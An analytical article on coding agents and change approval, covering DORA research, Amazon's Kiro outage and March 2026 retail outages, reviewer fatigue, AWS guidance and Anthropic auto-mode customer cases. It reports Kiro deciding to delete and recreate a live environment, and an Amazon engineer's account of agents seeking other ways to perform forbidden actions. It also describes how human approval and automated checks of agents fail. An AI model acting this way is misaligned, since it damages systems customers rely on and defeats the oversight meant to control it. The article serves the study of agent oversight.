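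DORA looked for evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher and found none. This result doesn't support the argument that the extra failures matter less because teams using AI can also repair them faster.

The researchers describe these results as comparisons, not effects, because people who use a lot of AI may differ in other ways. Their measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. The survey therefore can't distinguish teams that use AI heavily from teams that trust it too easily, and only the second group clearly needs to check more.

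DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time spent reviewing generated code a "verification tax" and argues that testing and change approval have to grow with the volume of code. Otherwise, developers write code faster, but it piles up waiting for manual security review. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, report from interviews and other qualitative research that the time engineers save often goes into verification.

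The 2026 report is a framework for estimating returns and contains no new survey. Its sample calculation subtracts $344,000 for extra downtime, but this figure is based on an assumed rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% (InfoQ, 2026).

DORA once presented peer review as a quick alternative to approval by a board. According to the published summary of *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk by DORA's leader (Harvey, 2026), code review is now one of the bottlenecks that companies need to get past.

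### Amazon's December incident

The best-known dispute about agents and approvals began with an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, and GeekWire, a technology news site, set out both sides.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

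Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, according to The Stack, and called this "not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

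Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The engineer had permissions that nobody had meant to grant, and the agent used them. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. That default did not prevent the deletion, so somebody must have approved it, changed the default, or granted permission in advance.

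Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule concerns access for agents. A colleague who approves a week's access once sees none of the actions that follow. Reviewing each change would show them much more, but they would have to do it all week.

### The March outages and "controlled friction"

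In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages. Most of the details come from internal documents that reporters obtained. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, summarises the ones Business Insider saw. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Another outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds the Financial Times' count of four severe incidents in a week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out.

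According to the documents, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president in the retail business, announced a 90-day programme covering roughly 335 critical systems. He called it "controlled friction". Before changing one of these systems, engineers had to get two people to review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using AI agents.

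Amazon published its reply on 11 March. Quinn (2026) points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks.

| | Leaked documents, as the press reported them | Amazon's public statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the incidents | A draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the line before the meeting it was for. | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. |
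| What the AI did | Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the 2 March outage. | An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. |
| How an error became an outage | On 5 March, a change went live without the formal documentation and approval process. | In the incident involving AI, Amazon's systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. |
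| New rules | Two reviewers and extra documentation for about 335 systems, for 90 days | No new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The report and Amazon's denial in the last row may both be true. The reported programme applies to anyone who changes a critical system, with or without AI, whereas Amazon denies having a rule aimed at engineers who use AI. Some commentators have missed this distinction. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes.

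The deleted line doesn't settle how much AI contributed either. Somebody may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

The 90 days would have run until about June. Even if outages clearly fell over that period, it would be hard to credit the second reviewer. The programme followed an exceptionally bad week, so the next few months would probably have been better anyway. Engineers who needed two reviews may also have made fewer changes, and the automated rules arrived at the same time. Amazon could learn more by counting how often the second reviewer stopped a change that the first had approved, and how many of those changes were faulty.

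### Whether such controls also stop people

If Amazon's explanations are right, they support controls that apply to people as well as agents. Amazon says an engineer with the wrong role could have deleted the same environment by hand. Narrower permissions would prevent the deletion whether the agent or the engineer initiated it.

An excessive permission may be riskier when an agent holds it than when an engineer does, though. An engineer can have one for years without using it, because most engineers would consider it absurd to delete a live system to fix a small fault. An agent that tries whatever its permissions allow is more likely to use it. Removing unneeded permissions should therefore prevent more damage as companies use more agents, even if each mistaken setting is a human error.

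A second reviewer protects less reliably. A colleague who knows the system may notice that an engineer is following bad advice from an old wiki page, but one who consults the same page won't. In the children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, a second nurse who had already heard the first nurse's answer made no measurable difference.

A second reviewer would also not have prevented the 5 March outage if, as the documents indicate, the change bypassed the approval process. An approval process that engineers can't skip would have been more useful. But such a hard stop can be dangerous when somebody needs to repair a failing system quickly. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, which removes one of the better reasons to bypass it.

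Limits on how far an error can spread are the controls that depend least on people's attention. For instance, a company can release a change to 1% of customers first and stop if orders fall. This works equally well whether an agent or an engineer made the mistake, and even if two reviewers approved it. Amazon said that its systems had let one error spread too far, so this kind of control fits its diagnosis better than requiring another approval does.

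### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

Three months after the outages, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people are bad at approving agents' actions. The Next Web reported his comments in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

Brandwine based his argument on "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. He gave the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He said people who approve agents' actions decline in the same way, from good work to acceptable work and "pretty quickly" to poor work.

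He gave no measurements, and the speed of the decline is the least certain part of his claim. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so their reviewing was poor from the start. If that is typical, rotating reviewers or giving them breaks won't be enough.

His alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so a log records that the agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the action. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task.

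Holding people responsible for an agent prevents deletions only if it makes them more careful when they set it up, and they can be careful only about dangers they foresee. Brandwine's own example shows how hard these are to foresee. An agent that has to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, much as Kiro reportedly did with its environment. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. He said that explaining that the action is forbidden because it would disrupt live systems gave "dramatically better results", but he offered no figures.

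### AWS's advice and whether the positions conflict

AWS also warns its customers that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and recommends approval only where human judgment would change the outcome. Under its guidance, agents can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. It advises using fixed rules rather than an AI model to identify risky actions, because a model that reads the same material as the agent can be misled by it. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should normally block the action.

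Parts of AWS's advice could bring the original problem back. A coding agent may make dozens of small edits in an hour, and a company that treated each as a low-risk change would still ask about all of them. AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning so that they understand the request, but they may approve a bad action if the explanation is persuasive.

Brandwine and AWS mostly agree, and neither rules out two-person review of critical systems. Brandwine objects to people answering a stream of requests from an agent. Someone reviewing a code change usually makes fewer decisions and sees more of the work at once, and limiting the two-person rule to about 335 systems reserves approval for high-risk cases.

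They differ more over how to handle the most dangerous actions. AWS's advice would require one or more people to approve an agent's request to delete a live database, while the fixed rules Brandwine describes would prevent the agent from deleting it at all. A ban is safer if reviewers don't pay attention, but somebody then has to do the occasional necessary deletion by hand.

The number of reviews could still turn agreement into conflict. A team that starts requiring two reviewers instead of one while AI doubles its output needs four times as many reviews. If the same people do them all, they will be in much the position Brandwine describes. DORA's warning against answering outages with more process would also apply, even though the reviewers are colleagues rather than a distant board.

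### Three companies that removed prompts

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that replaced most approval prompts with Claude Code's automated check. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website. None has a control group, and a company that had switched auto mode off after an accident would be unlikely to appear among them.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started building its own filter before auto mode existed. Engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Kai Zhou, a software engineer there, wrote a prototype that sent each proposed action to a small AI model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

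The prototype is close to the filtered arrangement that could, in theory, make reviewers more attentive. An agent that proposed 300 actions would have produced about 30 approval requests. But it isn't clear from the account how many harmful actions the model approved, or whether people read the remaining requests carefully. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. He now runs three or four sessions at once, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

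Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, fatigue from permission prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. For an engineer who would otherwise have done that, auto mode adds friction instead of removing it. The automated check makes that engineer safer if it is better than no check, even if it is worse than a careful reviewer.

Gusto found that auto mode had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, said that the blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence but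 comes from one person.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, including those outside engineering. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, said staff no longer had to watch their agents for hours and that this was "a weight off their shoulders". He also said the arrangement would be very dangerous without the company's records of what its agents do.

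None of the three men gave up manual approval completely. Zhou checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Kunsman approves each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Magnussen doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. All three ask for a human decision when a mistake would affect somebody else or a live system, which is close to what AWS recommends. But Zhou and Kunsman have to recognise dangerous work in advance and remember to change modes.

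### A quarter more code submissions

Anthropic claims that, among companies on its business plans, people who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether it compared them with their own earlier output or with people who hadn't adopted it. Either comparison could mislead, because keen users probably adopted auto mode first and would have submitted more anyway, and everyone's output may have risen as the models improved.

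Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The previous default interrupted people to ask for approval, so removing those requests was bound to lengthen the interval. It doesn't follow that people got more done, or that they would have wanted none of the interruptions.

If the 25% increase is real, somebody has to review the extra code. A team that used to submit 100 changes a month, 5 of them faulty, would now submit 125. If the quality stayed the same, about 6 would be faulty, and each reviewer would have a quarter more to read. To keep the number of faulty changes at 5, the team would have to reduce its fault rate from 5% to 4%. At Adobe and Nuro, agents in auto mode deliver finished pull requests for people to review, so some of the effort saved on prompts may go into reviewing those requests.

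Spotify had a much larger increase. Its monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of running software and its ability to reverse bad releases. Unlike a second reviewer, these measures don't require people to read every change. Relying on monitoring and reversal means accepting that some faults will reach users, which is reasonable for a broken playlist but not for a leaked password.
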